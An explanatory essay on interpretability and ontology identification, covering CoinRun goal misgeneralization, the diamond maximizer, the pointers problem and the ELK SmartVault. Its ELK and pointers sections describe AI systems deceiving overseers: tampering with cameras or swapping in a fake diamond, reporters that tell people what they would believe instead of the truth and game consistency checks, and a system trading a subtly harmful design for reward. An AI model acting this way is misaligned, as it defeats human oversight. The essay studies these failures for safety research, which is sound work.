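# Translating a model's internal concepts into human terms before its goals can be read

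## Why a goal cannot be read before its concepts are translated

Interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to explain in human terms what a trained system is doing. Safety researchers hope to use it to learn a system's goal by examining the system before it acts on that goal in a new setting. A system predicts what will happen using a world-model, its internal representation of its environment. The world-model divides the world into its own set of things and properties, called its ontology, and any goal the system has must be about those things. *Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?* (AGI is artificial general intelligence) gives the example of a machine that maximises the number of paperclips, which needs paperclips somewhere in its world-model to have anything to count. The difficulty is that the verifier, the person or institution trying to establish the goal, thinks in human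 concepts, which may not line up with the machine's.

Such a mismatch can stay hidden during training, as an experiment with the video game CoinRun shows. In the game, an agent starts at the left of a level, dodges enemies and obstacles, and earns its only reward by reaching a coin. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent on levels where the coin always lay at the right-hand end, next to a wall. They used reinforcement learning, which adjusts a network so that it earns more reward. When they then moved the coin to random places, the agent still got past the obstacles competently, but it generally ignored the coin and carried on to the end of the level. Anyone who had watched only the training levels would have said that the agent "gets the coin", and nothing in those levels would have shown that this label was wrong.

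Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment in *CoinRun*, and their agent picked up the coin in 59.13% of 50,000 test levels. A script that only moves right, sometimes jumping, got the coin 55.50% of the time, so the agent's success rate is little evidence that it is interested in coins. The small difference plausibly comes from the agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava. In one level, the agent jumps up and down against the right-hand wall with the coin in plain view behind it.

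More varied training helps. Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin at random in just 2% of training levels greatly improved results, and in the replication in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), scattering the coins over the rightmost fifth of the level was enough. But both remedies require someone to have already thought of the two labels that need separating.

"Moves right" and "goes to the wall" both describe what the agent does in the test levels. Langosco and colleagues separated the two by making the end wall permeable, and the agent went straight through it all 114 times it got there. So "moves right" still fits, at least for the part of the system that chooses actions. The critic, which estimates how much reward is still to come, gave its highest values to positions beside the wall, and the presence of the coin made no discernible difference to its estimates. A single training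 run had produced two different stand-ins for the coin.

Sometimes no short human phrase describes an agent's goal. In a related game, Keys and Chests, the agent earns reward for opening chests but goes out of its way to collect keys it doesn't need. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) describes the proxy goal in that game as difficult to define and instead counts the keys in the agent's inventory.

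### The problem in symbols

Write c₁, …, cₙ for the machine concepts, the categories a system uses internally, and let cᵢ(x) be 1 if concept i applies to situation x and 0 if it does not. A system with a goal ranks situations by some function of its own concepts:

U(x) = u(c₁(x), …, cₙ(x))

Suppose a verifier has somehow recovered this function and it is 5c₁ − 2c₂. The verifier now knows that the system favours c₁ and disfavours c₂, and in what proportion, but cannot tell whether c₁ stands for coins or for people. The verifier also needs a translation T, which assigns to each machine concept cᵢ a human concept T(cᵢ) that people can apply to cases. Replacing each cᵢ with T(cᵢ) gives a reading of the goal in human terms.

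That reading ranks every situation as the system does if each T(cᵢ) has the same extension as cᵢ. A concept's extension is all the actual and possible cases to which it applies, so the extension of "coin" includes coins in levels that nobody has built yet. No verifier can check a whole extension. In CoinRun, as Armstrong and colleagues describe it, a reward for getting the coin and a reward for reaching the right-hand end coincide on every training level and differ only on the test levels. The translations "has the coin" and "is at the right-hand end" therefore both pass every check that the training levels allow. A level with the coin in the middle is off-distribution, meaning that it is unlike the inputs used to fit and check the model or the translation.

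In *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, de Blanc (2011) considered an agent that replaces its own ontology. To keep using its old utility function U, the agent needs a map φ from new states to old ones, so that it can evaluate the new states with U∘φ. De Blanc also remarked that a programmer who assigns utilities by hand must be able to understand the ontology. Programmers can usually understand an ontology they designed, but they may not understand one that the agent learned from experience, and anyone verifying a trained network always has to work with a learned ontology.

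There may also be nothing for T to assign. *The Pointers Problem*, an essay about human values, begins by noting that people care mostly about latent variables, which are quantities that a model posits to explain its observations but does not observe. It then considers which variables in the environment, or in another world-model, correspond to them. Some latent variables have no counterpart. A person can care about the happiness of ghosts, for example, even though ghosts do not exist. A machine's goal could contain a similar term, and an accurate reading would have to leave that symbol untranslated.

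*Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?* expects a model's concepts to differ little from human ones for everyday kinds such as dogs and tables, since there may be no better way to predict what people count as a dog than to use the properties people use. It expects large differences in physics and mathematics, where people themselves keep replacing old concepts with more useful ones. It also allows that a system that learns a human language may pick up much of the ontology that comes with it. These arguments are reasonable, but they don't rest on experiments. CoinRun shows that a mismatch can matter even when the concepts are familiar, since "coin" and "right" are both ordinary words and the only difficulty was telling which one applied.

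### Locating a concept, fixing its reference, finding its use

Anyone who tries to build T from a network's internals faces three separate questions that are easy to confuse: which internal state represents a concept, what the concept refers to, and how the goal uses it.

A neural network computes in stages called layers. In the CoinRun agent, the first layer takes in the pixels of the screen and the last puts out a move. An activation is the list of numbers that a network computes at one layer for one input position. For the word "bridge" in a sentence, a large language model might compute some 10,000 numbers at each layer. These numbers do not each stand for one concept. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, notes that the units that produce them are often polysemantic, meaning that the same unit responds strongly to distinct concepts and influences behaviour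 connected with each. Researchers have therefore looked for concepts elsewhere, but they disagree about where. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) lists four different things called "features", from single neurons to parts of a circuit.

Researchers mostly use two tools to locate concepts in a model. A probe is a small classifier trained to detect a labelled property from the model's activations, such as whether a picture shows a cat. A sparse autoencoder is a network that splits activations into many rarely active components, called features, which somebody labels afterwards. The philosopher David Chalmers describes a well-known example in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Researchers at Anthropic trained a sparse autoencoder with 34 million features on the company's model Claude 3 Sonnet. Only about 100 features were active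 at a time. One feature responded to the Golden Gate Bridge, and when the researchers amplified it, the model talked about the bridge obsessively.

In both cases the human word comes from outside the model. The Golden Gate component also responds to other bridges, so its label is too narrow. Just under half of the components seemed interpretable, and Claude itself did the interpreting. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) uses a stricter test, in which a feature counts as human-interpretable if it reliably activates when the concept appears in the input and if manipulating it changes the corresponding concept in the output. This test is sensible, but somebody has to choose the inputs, so it can check only a sample of the cases a feature covers. The word "feature" can also cause a problem. *Understanding AI from the Inside* uses it for any representation that corresponds to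 a human-interpretable concept. On that definition a machine concept with no human counterpart is not a feature, so a complete list of features could leave out what the goal is about.

Locating a state inside a model does not settle what the state refers to. According to Chalmers, most theories of mental content appeal to information, to use, or to both. On an information principle, a state represents whatever it correlates with under the right conditions, as when a neuron represents an edge because it fires when there is one. On a use principle, a state represents whatever the processing and behaviour it drives are directed at. Correlation works less well for abstract concepts such as democracy, and use is often compatible with several interpretations. In CoinRun, correlation does not settle even a concrete concept, because anything inside the agent that tracked the coin's position during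 training tracked the end of the level equally well.

A verifier could have a perfect list of a system's active concepts and still not know its goals, because the list doesn't show what role each concept plays in them. Chalmers points out that if the concepts *kill* and *humans* are both active, the system might be representing "kill humans" or "don't kill humans". Even knowing the whole proposition is not enough, because a system can predict an outcome, suppose it or aim to bring it about. Probes work best for belief-like states. To train one for goals, researchers would need examples with known goals, which they lack.

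### What a verifier has to go on

A verifier can draw on the system's behaviour, its internals and its own statements. None of these comes with a dictionary.

Behaviour at least suggests that a model can have a goal to read. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 108 agents to seek coloured shapes in mazes, then offered them pairs of objects in 276 test environments. Nothing in training rewarded consistent choices between two objects. Yet when they gave each object a single score per agent, the scores correctly predicted the favoured object in 89.73% of held-out pairs. These preferences depended more on properties of the training object than on the object as a whole, and more on shape than on colour. The maze agent of Langosco and colleagues favoured colour instead. After training on a yellow line, it chose a yellow gem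 over a red line 89% of the time. So a verifier cannot tell in advance which property an agent has learned to seek.

A model's most recent training objective does not settle what its goal is either. Brown and Young took agents that sought one object and fine-tuned copies of them (trained them further) to seek another. The copies still preferred the first object's properties, even where the second object lacked them.

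More observation would rule out some possible goals, but *The Pointers Problem* gives a reason why it cannot leave only one. Even a perfectly rational agent may value something its choices never affect, such as the happiness of strangers it will never meet, and then its choices will not reveal how much it values that thing.

A verifier with access to a model's internals is in some ways better off than anyone who has tried to interpret a person. In the 1970s the philosopher David Lewis asked how one could get from all the physical facts about a man called Karl to his beliefs and desires. Nobody has all those facts about a person, but Chalmers notes that researchers can have nearly all the computational facts about a neural network. They still have to work out what the computations mean, and a probe fitted on familiar inputs may give wrong readings on unfamiliar ones. Hilary Putnam also argued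 that internal facts are not enough, even in principle, to determine what a word refers to. He imagined a Twin Earth where a different liquid looks and behaves just like water, and the word "water" refers to that liquid, although nothing in the speakers' heads need differ from ours. If the same holds for machines, the verifier needs facts about the system's surroundings as well as its weights. Chalmers thinks this problem is limited, because a description such as "the clear liquid around here" will often be enough.

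A system's own statements are in human words, but they still need translating, as *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) explains. A system trained to say whether code is correct, with labels that are never wrong, may learn to report either whether the code is correct or what the human engineer would say. Both policies are optimal on the training data, so the word "correct" in its answers has two possible translations, as the CoinRun agent's target did. Chains of thought, the intermediate reasoning that many models write out, also often misdescribe the process that produced the answer, according to Chalmers. *Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?* observes that asking works between people only when the other party is honest, has a language and shares one's ontology at least in outline. We can't assume that a machine shares the verifier's ontology, because that is what is in question.

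Ten cases each examine part of the problem, and most concern reference or use. A thought experiment about a machine built to maximise diamonds tests whether its goal can still refer to diamonds when its picture of physics changes. Another, about a guarded vault, tests whether training can get a model to report what it represents instead of what a human observer would conclude. A theorem about two idealised Bayesian reasoners gives conditions under which a translation must exist. Experiments on how models and people sort everyday objects test how closely two concepts must agree to count as the same. The chess program AlphaZero provides examples of concepts that players have no words for. The legal puzzle "no vehicles in the park" concerns the human side of T, where words may lack sharp boundaries. Probes for truth test whether a label that fits familiar statements still fits unfamiliar ones.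 Language models that describe other models' activations test how far anyone can trust a fluent translation, while fine-tuned copies and training checkpoints test how long a good translation remains accurate. In the tenth case, researchers planted an objective in a model, which makes it possible to test whether the relations between concepts reveal a goal.

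## The diamond maximizer: keeping a goal fixed when the world-model changes

In CoinRun, the agent kept its concepts and only the levels changed. A system that goes on learning may also change its concepts, and then a goal defined over the old ones may have nothing to apply to. *Ontology identification problem*, an article on Arbital, a website set up by the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, explores this with a thought experiment. Someone with unlimited computing power wants to write a program that turns as much of the universe as possible into diamond. Diamond is a convenient goal because it seems to have an exact definition, carbon atoms covalently bonded to four other carbon atoms, so nobody has to settle hard questions about values first. But then the agent discovers that atoms are not basic. They have nuclei, which contain protons, which contain quarks, which may contain something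 smaller still.

Arbital points out that the programmers might not know what diamonds ultimately consist of, or they might know that but be unable to find diamonds inside the agent's model. The second problem would probably arise first, since an agent is likely to find a more efficient way to represent diamonds long before it discovers new physics.

### How the obvious fixes fail

The simplest approach is to hand-code the definition of diamond. Suppose the programmers know atomic physics but not nuclear physics, and they build an agent whose every hypothesis is a simulated universe of atoms. Each atom is represented by a type number (6 for carbon) and a list of the atoms it is bonded to. In any future the agent considers, the utility function can count the type-6 atoms that have exactly four type-6 neighbours. The agent then sees the results of quantum experiments. No simple universe of atoms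 produces these results directly, so the simplest remaining hypothesis is a universe containing a giant computer, made of atoms, that simulates quantum physics and feeds the results to the agent's webcam. The agent would then try to maximise diamond in the universe outside that computer. According to Arbital, it isn't obvious how such an agent would behave, but there is no reason to expect it to make diamonds in our universe.

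Letting the agent consider universes made of quarks doesn't help if its utility function stays the same. Those universes contain no type-6 tokens, so the function gives them all the same value, and the agent still acts only for the sake of the atomic universes. Common sense suggests that the agent should redefine carbon as any atom whose nucleus has six protons. According to Arbital, which calls this step utility rebinding, there is no known general formula for it. The step can also involve a value judgement. Carbon-14 forms the same bonds as ordinary carbon but has two extra neutrons, and the old definition doesn't settle whether it counts. Arbital compares this to deciding whether a chimpanzee is a person after learning that minds have parts and that chimpanzees have some of them.

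The programmers could instead teach the concept with labelled pictures. An agent that values the pictures can satisfy its goal by building a device that takes over its webcam, so it has to value what causes the pictures instead. But a picture of a diamond has many causes, including the light, the stone and the pressure that formed the stone, and the labels must single out one of them. The labels may also fit two concepts equally well, as they did in CoinRun. A commenter on *Implications of automated ontology identification*, a post about this kind of learning, concludes that when this happens, no method can guarantee the right answer in a new case. One of the post's authors replies that the same argument would prove that no classifier can learn to tell cats from dogs, which classifiers can do.

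That reply works for ordinary pictures, but the same author gives a case where it doesn't. Suppose an operation would turn a pet dog into its mirror image. Every organ would look healthy, yet the dog would starve because its mirrored biology could not use any food on Earth. Nobody would mind if a diamond were mirrored or a dog were merely turned around. People who had never heard of mirror-image molecules could label many healthy dogs without indicating that mirroring a dog matters. The missing information is about what people want from dogs, and the author doubts that it could come from the labels.

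Another commenter suggests that the learner could label odd cases "ambiguous", and the agent could steer towards futures where the diamond is unmistakably present. This is sensible advice for someone building an agent, but it is less useful to a verifier, because the system under examination may not prefer futures that its examiners find easy to classify.

The programmers could also search the new model for whatever resembles the old concept. They might look for objects that consist of six parts of each of three kinds and bond to four similar objects in a tetrahedron, and repeat the search whenever the model changed. This works only if they can list the model's parts, which they can't do for an arbitrary program that predicts the webcam well, because only its output has a known meaning. Arbital therefore suggests restricting the agent to causal models with explicit categories, but the best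 causal model might still be a simulation of some other, unreadable program. The description can also be wrong in detail. If the three kinds of part are electrons, protons and neutrons, the search misses carbon-14, which has eight neutrons.

The agent also cannot always ask its programmers what they meant, because it would first have to find them in its new world-model, and its old ontology described them as made of carbon atoms too.

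One commenter on Arbital's page objects that the toy example creates the problem. Diamond is so easy to define that people are tempted to write the definition directly into the agent's ontology, which nobody would try with a realistic goal. The commenter argues that if an agent learned from its perceptions what a programmer is, it should be able to identify programmers again in the same way after adopting the new physics. This is a good objection to the hand-coded agent, and today's systems do learn their concepts. But the proposal relies on learning from examples, so the problem with the mirror-image dog applies here too.

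### De Blanc's map between two ontologies

De Blanc gives a procedure for finding the map φ from new states to old ones that an agent needs after replacing its ontology. Both ontologies are finite state models whose states the agent never observes directly. At each step the agent acts, the model moves to some state, and that state produces a sensor reading. For each action x, a table T₀ˣ gives the probability of moving from any old state to any other, and a table A₀ gives the probability of each sensor reading in each old state. T₁ˣ and A₁ do the same for the new ontology. The agent's possible actions and sensor readings are the same in both models.

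The map φ gives each new state a probability distribution over old states. De Blanc wants φ to depend only on the structure of the two models, whatever names the states have, and to be as close as possible to a perfect one-to-one match. He therefore fits it together with a second map, ψ, from old states to new ones, and looks for the pair that minimises

Σₓ D(T₁ˣ ‖ ψT₀ˣφ) + D(A₁ ‖ A₀φ) + Σₓ D(T₀ˣ ‖ φT₁ˣψ) + D(A₀ ‖ A₁ψ)

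D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how badly one set of probabilities approximates another and is zero when they are equal. The expression ψT₀ˣφ translates a new state into the old ontology, predicts what action x will do there, and translates the result back. If the maps are good, this result agrees with the new ontology's prediction. The second sum makes the same comparison in the opposite direction, and the terms with A compare the predicted sensor readings. Under U∘φ, the value of a new state is the average value of the old states that φ assigns to it.

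De Blanc tried this on an agent that believes it is in a corridor of four squares. It can move left or right, it can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or in between, and its goal is to stand at the right end. Then it learns that the corridor has five squares. De Blanc searched for φ from random starting points, found several local optima and took the best of ten runs. The resulting φ maps each end to the same end of the old corridor, the second square to the old second and the fourth to the old third. It maps the middle square to the old second with probability 0.503 and to the old third with probability 0.496. The translated goal gives the right end a value of 1 and every other square 0, as most people would expect.

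The example works partly because the agent can see the right end. Suppose its goal had been to stand on the third of the four squares. The same φ would give the fourth of the five squares a value of 1 and the middle one 0.496, so the agent would head for the fourth. That is correct if the goal was to stand next to the right end, but if it was to stand two steps from the left end, the agent should go to the middle. Both descriptions fit the same square in the old corridor, and nothing in the two models shows which one the programmer meant.

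More than one translation can fit even when de Blanc's sum is zero, the best possible score. A smaller example, not de Blanc's, shows this with three states. The old ontology has a hall and two side rooms, A and B. The agent's only action takes it from the hall to either room with probability ½, and from either room back to the hall. Its sensor shows "hall" or "room", and its goal gives A a value of 1 and everything else 0. The new ontology also has a hall and two rooms, C and D, with the same probabilities. Suppose φ matches the halls, sends C to A with probability p and otherwise to B, and sends D to B with probability p and otherwise to A, while ψ mixes the rooms in the same way. De Blanc's sum is then zero for every p. But U∘φ gives C a value of p and D a value of 1 − p, so C may be worth more than D, less or the same, depending on p. This agent can neither see nor choose which room it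 is in, so the ambiguity would never show in its behaviour, although it would in the corridor.

De Blanc calls the method ad hoc and says that it isn't tractable for large ontologies.

### The pointers problem

De Blanc's agent translates between two ontologies of its own. *The Pointers Problem*, by John Wentworth, raises the same question about a person and an AI meant to serve that person's values. Wentworth models the person as an ideal reasoner who chooses the action with the highest expected utility E[u(X)], where X stands for the variables in the person's own model of the world. Most of these are latent variables, such as trees, cars and other people's happiness. The person wants u to actually be high, not just estimated to be high, but u may not be defined outside the person's model. If the AI keeps its own, better model, it may therefore have nothing to put into u, but if it adopts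 the person's model instead, it may predict badly.

Asking people to judge outcomes does not solve this problem. Wentworth imagines an AI that shows people pictures of possible worlds and asks them to rank them. They give low ranks to worlds where mass graves appear in the news, and the AI concludes that they prefer killings that go unreported. The AI could describe its planned actions instead, but some actions have no counterpart in a person's world-model, just as a premodern person would have had no concept of genetic engineering.

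Wentworth thinks some concepts can carry over between world-models. "Tree" refers to a repeating pattern, and even an alien with a very different world-model could notice that examining one tree tells you about others. In his later work on natural latents, which includes a theorem about two Bayesian agents, he tries to specify when such a shared concept must exist.

A reviewer of the essay notes how close it is to de Blanc's paper and proposes building the translation in from the start. The person begins with a loose base model of the world, and every hypothesis they might later adopt must refine it and come with a map ι from its own states to the base states. A reward r defined on the base model then becomes r∘ι on each hypothesis. This has the same form as U∘φ, but nobody has to search for the map after a crisis, because hypotheses without one are not allowed. The base model can never change,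 which is a weakness, though the reviewer thinks it can be loose enough to fit many possible worlds. The hand-coded diamond agent's base model, a universe of atoms, was too specific.

Others in the discussion doubted that any general method could find the right translation, because the right one depends on the person's preferences. Someone might justify nearly all their values as ways of making their ancestors happy, then stop believing that their ancestors still exist. They might abandon the values, keep them for other reasons, or keep them and treat the ancestors' happiness as a figure of speech. Wentworth agreed that such cases have no obviously correct answer, but he expected them to be fairly rare and thought a good method could flag them as errors.

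The most direct reply is that language models already understand what people mean. A model asked to pass the butter can tell which butter is meant without being given a mathematical definition. This is hard to dispute, but Wentworth had already answered a similar argument by separating understanding from motivation. Suppose a system learns to maximise how often someone pushes a button, and that person promises to push it in return for a design for a fusion generator. The system may understand exactly what the person wants and still hand over a design with side effects that the person won't notice until after pushing the button.

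### One problem or several

Pärnpuu (2016), in *Ontology Identification Problem In Computational Agents*, argues that researchers have been treating several problems of unequal difficulty as one. Some changes to a model alter its level of detail. The easiest of these have a bridge law, which identifies a term of one theory with a term of another, as when physicists explain heat as molecular motion. Changes are harder to handle when one category corresponds to many at another level, as pain does to different brain states in different creatures. The hardest changes replace the old concepts altogether. On this view, Newton and Einstein mean different things by "mass". Other changes keep the level of detail but alter the context, either because the model now covers more or less of the world or because people have begun to use a word differently.

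The diamond goal moves between these classes as the agent's physics changes. The step from atoms to nuclei seems to need only a simple bridge law, but even this easy case requires a choice between two. One defines carbon as whatever has six protons. The other also requires six neutrons, and it fits nearly all the carbon that anyone has handled. Once the agent knows about isotopes, carbon is one category with several kinds of nucleus under it. In quantum physics, as de Blanc notes, atoms are no longer clearly defined objects, so the goal belongs with the hardest cases.

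Changes of context hardly affect Arbital's version, because its goal already covers the whole universe and its definition comes from physics. They would affect a diamond factory, where somebody would have to say whether carbon on other planets was in scope if the control system learned about it. Jewellers might also disagree about whether a laboratory-grown stone is a real diamond. Pärnpuu makes a similar change to de Blanc's corridor. The agent moves left and right along one row of a square grid, and then a different row turns out to have a fifth square, so "the right end" might now mean a square that the agent can't reach.

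So the ranking is a fair guide to difficulty, but it applies only to a change that somebody has already understood. Pärnpuu accepts that most real cases mix the types, and that an agent would first have to recognise which type of change it faced. For changes of environment, Pärnpuu suggests that the agent compare its success rate under the old and new models and keep the model with the higher rate. That seems risky, since an agent could follow this rule by adopting whatever interpretation made its goal easiest to achieve.

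### Reading a goal instead of loading one

All of these proposals are about loading a goal into a machine, where somebody knows what they mean by diamond and wants the machine to keep pursuing it. A verifier instead starts with, at best, a utility function V recovered from the machine and defined over the machine's states, and wants to know how V ranks the situations that people can describe. This requires a map from human states to machine states, which is the role of ψ in de Blanc's method. The composition V∘ψ then gives the machine's utility for each human state.

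Whenever the machine distinguishes more states than the verifier does, some different goals will look identical after translation, however carefully someone chooses the map. Suppose the verifier's model divides the corridor into four squares and the machine's divides it into five, and the machine's only goal is to stand on the middle square. De Blanc's ψ sends the verifier's second square to the middle one with probability 0.270 and the third with probability 0.283. The verifier therefore reads a weak preference for both inner squares, although the machine has a strong preference for a square that the verifier's model lacks. The verifier would get the same reading from a machine that gives the middle square no value but values its second and fourth squares at about 0.38 and 0.40.

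The verifier also did not choose the starting concept. A programmer can compare any proposed rebinding of "diamond" with what they intended, but when training produced the concept, there is no intention to compare it with. This makes the verifier's work easier in one respect, because they only need to know whether the machine counts carbon-14, while the programmer has to make a value judgment about whether it should count. But if the machine has never represented isotopes, there may be no answer yet, and the verifier would have to predict how the machine will rebind its goal when it starts to represent them.

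Even a perfect reading of the utility function can mislead. Someone inspecting the hand-coded diamond agent could see that it counts carbon atoms bonded to four others, and would predict that it will make diamonds. After the quantum experiments, that prediction would have no basis. The utility function would be the same, but the agent would now believe that the atoms it cares about are outside the universe it can see. The verifier therefore has to read the world-model along with the goal, and check both again as the system learns.

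## The guarded vault: getting a model to report what it knows in human terms

Reading a world-model would be much easier if the verifier could ask it questions in ordinary words and trust the answers. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) asked how to train a system to answer truthfully even when nobody can check. They wrote for the Alignment Research Center, which works on AI safety theory. In their example, a building called the SmartVault protects a diamond with a vast array of sensors and actuators. The owner doesn't know how to operate the actuators, so an AI does.

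The system contains a predictor, which takes the camera footage so far and a possible sequence of actions, and forecasts what the camera will show next. People judge how good the forecasts look, a second model learns to imitate their judgements, and the system carries out the actions whose predicted footage scores best. Many action sequences are too complicated for anyone to follow. The system may therefore choose one that replaces the diamond with a fake or tampers with the camera, since the footage would look just as good.

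The owner could install more cameras, but a capable enough system might find plans that deceive all of them. Christiano and colleagues would rather use what the predictor already represents. If the predictor correctly forecasts that the camera will keep showing a diamond because someone has tampered with it, the tampering must appear somewhere in the predictor's calculations.

The vault problem concerns what a system represents, while a verifier wants to know the system's goal. Solving the vault problem would still supply much of the translation T. Someone who could get the model to report whether a diamond is present in any situation could check whether a machine concept in the goal applies to the same situations as "diamond".

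### Two reporters with the same score

The obvious approach is to attach a reporter to the predictor, an extra output that can read the predictor's internal calculations and answer questions about them. Its designers train it on scenes in which people can be sure what happened, for example because a weak AI is operating the vault and any tampering is easy to see. Training reduces the reporter's loss, a measure of how far its answers are from the human labels.

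Christiano and colleagues assume that the predictor and the human both use Bayes nets, networks of variables with arrows showing which depends on which, to work out what the reporter might learn. The human's net has a variable for the diamond's location, with values such as "inside the vault" and "in a robber's pack". The predictor's net might instead have a variable for every point in space, recording what is there. A direct translator finds the diamond among those points and answers with the human value that matches its coordinates. A human simulator ignores where the predictor's net places the diamond and predicts what a person would conclude from only the footage and the actions.

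Suppose there are 1,000 training scenes, the camera works in all of them, and people label every one correctly. The direct translator gives the true answer and the human simulator gives the answer a person would give, and in every scene both match the label. The two have the same loss, so the training data can't distinguish them. Their answers differ only when a hacked camera shows a diamond that is gone. The translator then says the diamond isn't there, while the simulator says it is. If people had mislabelled five of the training scenes, the simulator would have the lower loss, because it would reproduce the five mistakes.

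Better labels can rule out some bad reporters, but not all of them. A person could operate the vault, tamper with the camera on purpose, and then label the footage. Observers would miss some of these tricks, so a reporter that simulated an ordinary observer would mislabel that footage. But the operator still thinks in human concepts, so a reporter that checked for every trick a person could devise would match the operator's labels. It would still miss an attack that relied on a fact about transistors that no human knows.

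### The mismatch in symbols

A formal version of the problem, which predates the vault example, shows exactly where the two reporters differ. S is the set of possible histories of the world in the human's model, and P is the probability distribution the human assigns to them. Ω is the set of possible observations, such as videos, and O(s) is the observation that history s would produce. The AI has its own histories S′, probabilities P′ and observation function O′, but shares Ω with the human. A function Answer(q, p) gives the answer to question q for a probability distribution p over human histories. It isn't defined for distributions over S′, so the AI cannot apply it directly to its own beliefs.

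After an observation ω, the human simulator's answer is

Answer(q, P(s | O(s) = ω))

The direct translator needs a map c from S′ to S, which does the same job as de Blanc's φ. It first works out what the AI believes and then translates the result:

Answer(q, c(P′(s′ | O′(s′) = ω)))

The human simulator also contains a translation, an indirect map c\*. It turns each AI history s′ into a video and then into whatever a human would infer from that video, P(s | O(s) = O′(s′)). Suppose two AI histories, REAL′ and FAKE′, produce the same video. In REAL′ the diamond is in the vault, and in FAKE′ the diamond is gone and a hacked camera shows a picture of it. The intended map c distinguishes the two histories, but c\* must treat them identically because it depends only on the video.

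Suppose, with invented numbers, that the human initially assigns 98% to a diamond in the vault, 1.9% to an empty vault with a working camera, and 0.1% to an empty vault with a camera that shows a fake diamond. The video then shows a diamond, which rules out an empty vault with a working camera. The human's probability that the diamond is there rises to 0.98/0.981, or about 99.9%. The predictor has tracked what the actions did to the camera and might assign 95% to the fake. If asked for the probability that the diamond is there, the simulator would report 99.9% and the translator 5%.

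It might be possible to detect c\* by its erratic behavior, but this requires a measure of which AI histories are similar, which is hard to learn without already having a translation. For example, if the hacked picture flickers just enough for people to notice, c moves from one history with a hacked camera to a very similar one, whereas c\* jumps from a safe diamond to a stolen one.

### Penalties that should favour the translator

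Since the labels alone can't select the translator, Christiano and colleagues looked for a penalty to add to the loss. They tested ideas through a game in which a builder proposed a training method and a breaker described a possible world where it would fail. They rejected a method if the breaker found even one such world, however unlikely. They chose this harsh standard because a method that works on current systems might stop working soon after systems outsmart people, leaving little time to find another.

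One proposal penalizes complexity, which is meant to favor a direct translator over a human simulator, because the translator only has to record how each human concept appears in the predictor, while the simulator must contain the whole human world-model. With a large enough predictor, though, the simulator becomes the simpler of the two, because the human model has a fixed size and there is no obvious limit to how far the predictor's model can be from it. If the predictor represents the world as physical fields, for example, a translator has to get from fields to atoms, then to molecules, then to solid objects before it can count the people in a room.

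Penalizing computation time looks more promising. The simulator has to reason through the human's model to answer even one question, whereas the translator can reuse reasoning that the predictor has already done. This advantage might grow with the predictor. However, looking anything up among 10¹³ variables may take a lot of computation, and the simulator may not need to do any hard reasoning to match the labels. Some inference problems are very hard, such as reading an encrypted message without the key, but a translator might fail at those too. The paper leaves open whether somebody could design a training set of problems that are hard only for the simulator.

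Training could also penalize a reporter for depending on the predicted footage, which the predictor computes last. Suppose a thief puts a fake screen in front of the camera and the screen later rips. The translator can answer as soon as the predictor has computed the theft. The simulator must wait until the predictor has also computed the rip, because it can't tell before then that people will notice. The counterexample is a more careful thief, who first makes the camera show a diamond permanently and will steal the real one only if nobody can find out. Once the camera is compromised, people will certainly believe the diamond is safe, though the predictor may not have computed yet whether the theft succeeds. A reporter can then save time by answering "yes" whenever the diamond will be safe *or* people will believe that it is.

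The last of these proposals compares answers across scenes. If two break-ins are nearly identical and the reporter mentions tampering only in the one where a person could see it, the designers should suspect a human simulator. This comparison would repeatedly expose a simulator that treats each scene separately. But a more sophisticated one could also simulate the consistency checks and choose answers that pass them. Christiano and colleagues suspect that such a strategy always exists, since otherwise consistency alone would be enough to determine the truth. They also say that this argument is far from conclusive, because cheating might take more computation than answering honestly.

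These counterexamples show that no penalty on the list works in every conceivable world. They are much weaker evidence about what would happen in practice, and "Eliciting Latent Knowledge" describes it as plausible at first sight that even the basic method would produce a direct translator. In 2021 Christiano put the chance that there is a solution that works even in the worst case at perhaps 50%.

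The problem is also narrower than the diamond maximizer's. "Eliciting Latent Knowledge" has no formal definition of what a model "knows", so it covers only clear cases. The question must be about something concrete, the model must be able to predict how people use the words, and some feature of its calculations must track the fact and be the reason its predictions are good. The question of whether someone has secretly replaced the diamond with a fake meets these conditions, but whether carbon-14 counts as diamond does not, because people haven't settled the answer.

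### Whether a guaranteed method would prove too much

The post that supplied the mirror-image dog responds to the vault problem by arguing that no automatic method could come with a guarantee. It starts with a yes-or-no question and an "easy set" of cases, which people can recognise as easy and always answer correctly. The training labels are a finite sample from this set. The method must find a reporter that never answers "yes" when the truth is "no", although it may wrongly answer "no". The reporter must also answer "yes" in at least one case outside the easy set, since otherwise it would be useless.

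Together, these modest-looking demands imply that the method can eventually answer every case, however strange, as long as someone can always find a predictor whose calculations contain the necessary information. Every new "yes" is certain to be correct, so it can be added to the easy set. Running the method on the larger set then yields another new "yes", and this can be repeated until no cases are left.

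The authors think this is absurd, because how people extend a concept to strange cases depends on their purposes. In their example, the organisers of a paragliding event distinguished licensed from unlicensed pilots. Then a very experienced pilot arrived from another country without the licence. The organisers could have adjusted their categories in several sensible ways, and they chose one that suited their aims. As with the mirrored dog, labels for factual questions don't reveal those aims. The method couldn't avoid the problem by stopping before the strange cases either, because it would have to know when people would want to adjust their concepts, which also depends on their aims.

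The post acknowledges that it has no formal proof, and commenters found several gaps in its argument. One is that a program can keep improving forever without ever covering every case. For example, a program that classifies Hungarian essays of up to 100,000 characters could accept slightly longer ones by deleting one space from the end, then two, and so on. It would handle new cases at every step but never learn to classify a longer essay that ends in a word.

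Small errors also accumulate. If a reporter is wrong about one case in 1,024 and the process runs for half a million rounds, the chance of never adding a wrong label is about 1 in 10²²³. The authors agreed that absolute certainty was too much to ask. Other commenters pointed out that repetition can't create information, since an ideal Bayesian would draw every justified conclusion from the labels at once. The authors accepted this but replied that nobody knows how far those conclusions extend. One commenter suggested lowering a reporter's confidence as it moves away from the labelled cases, so that its guesses are never treated as equal to the original labels.

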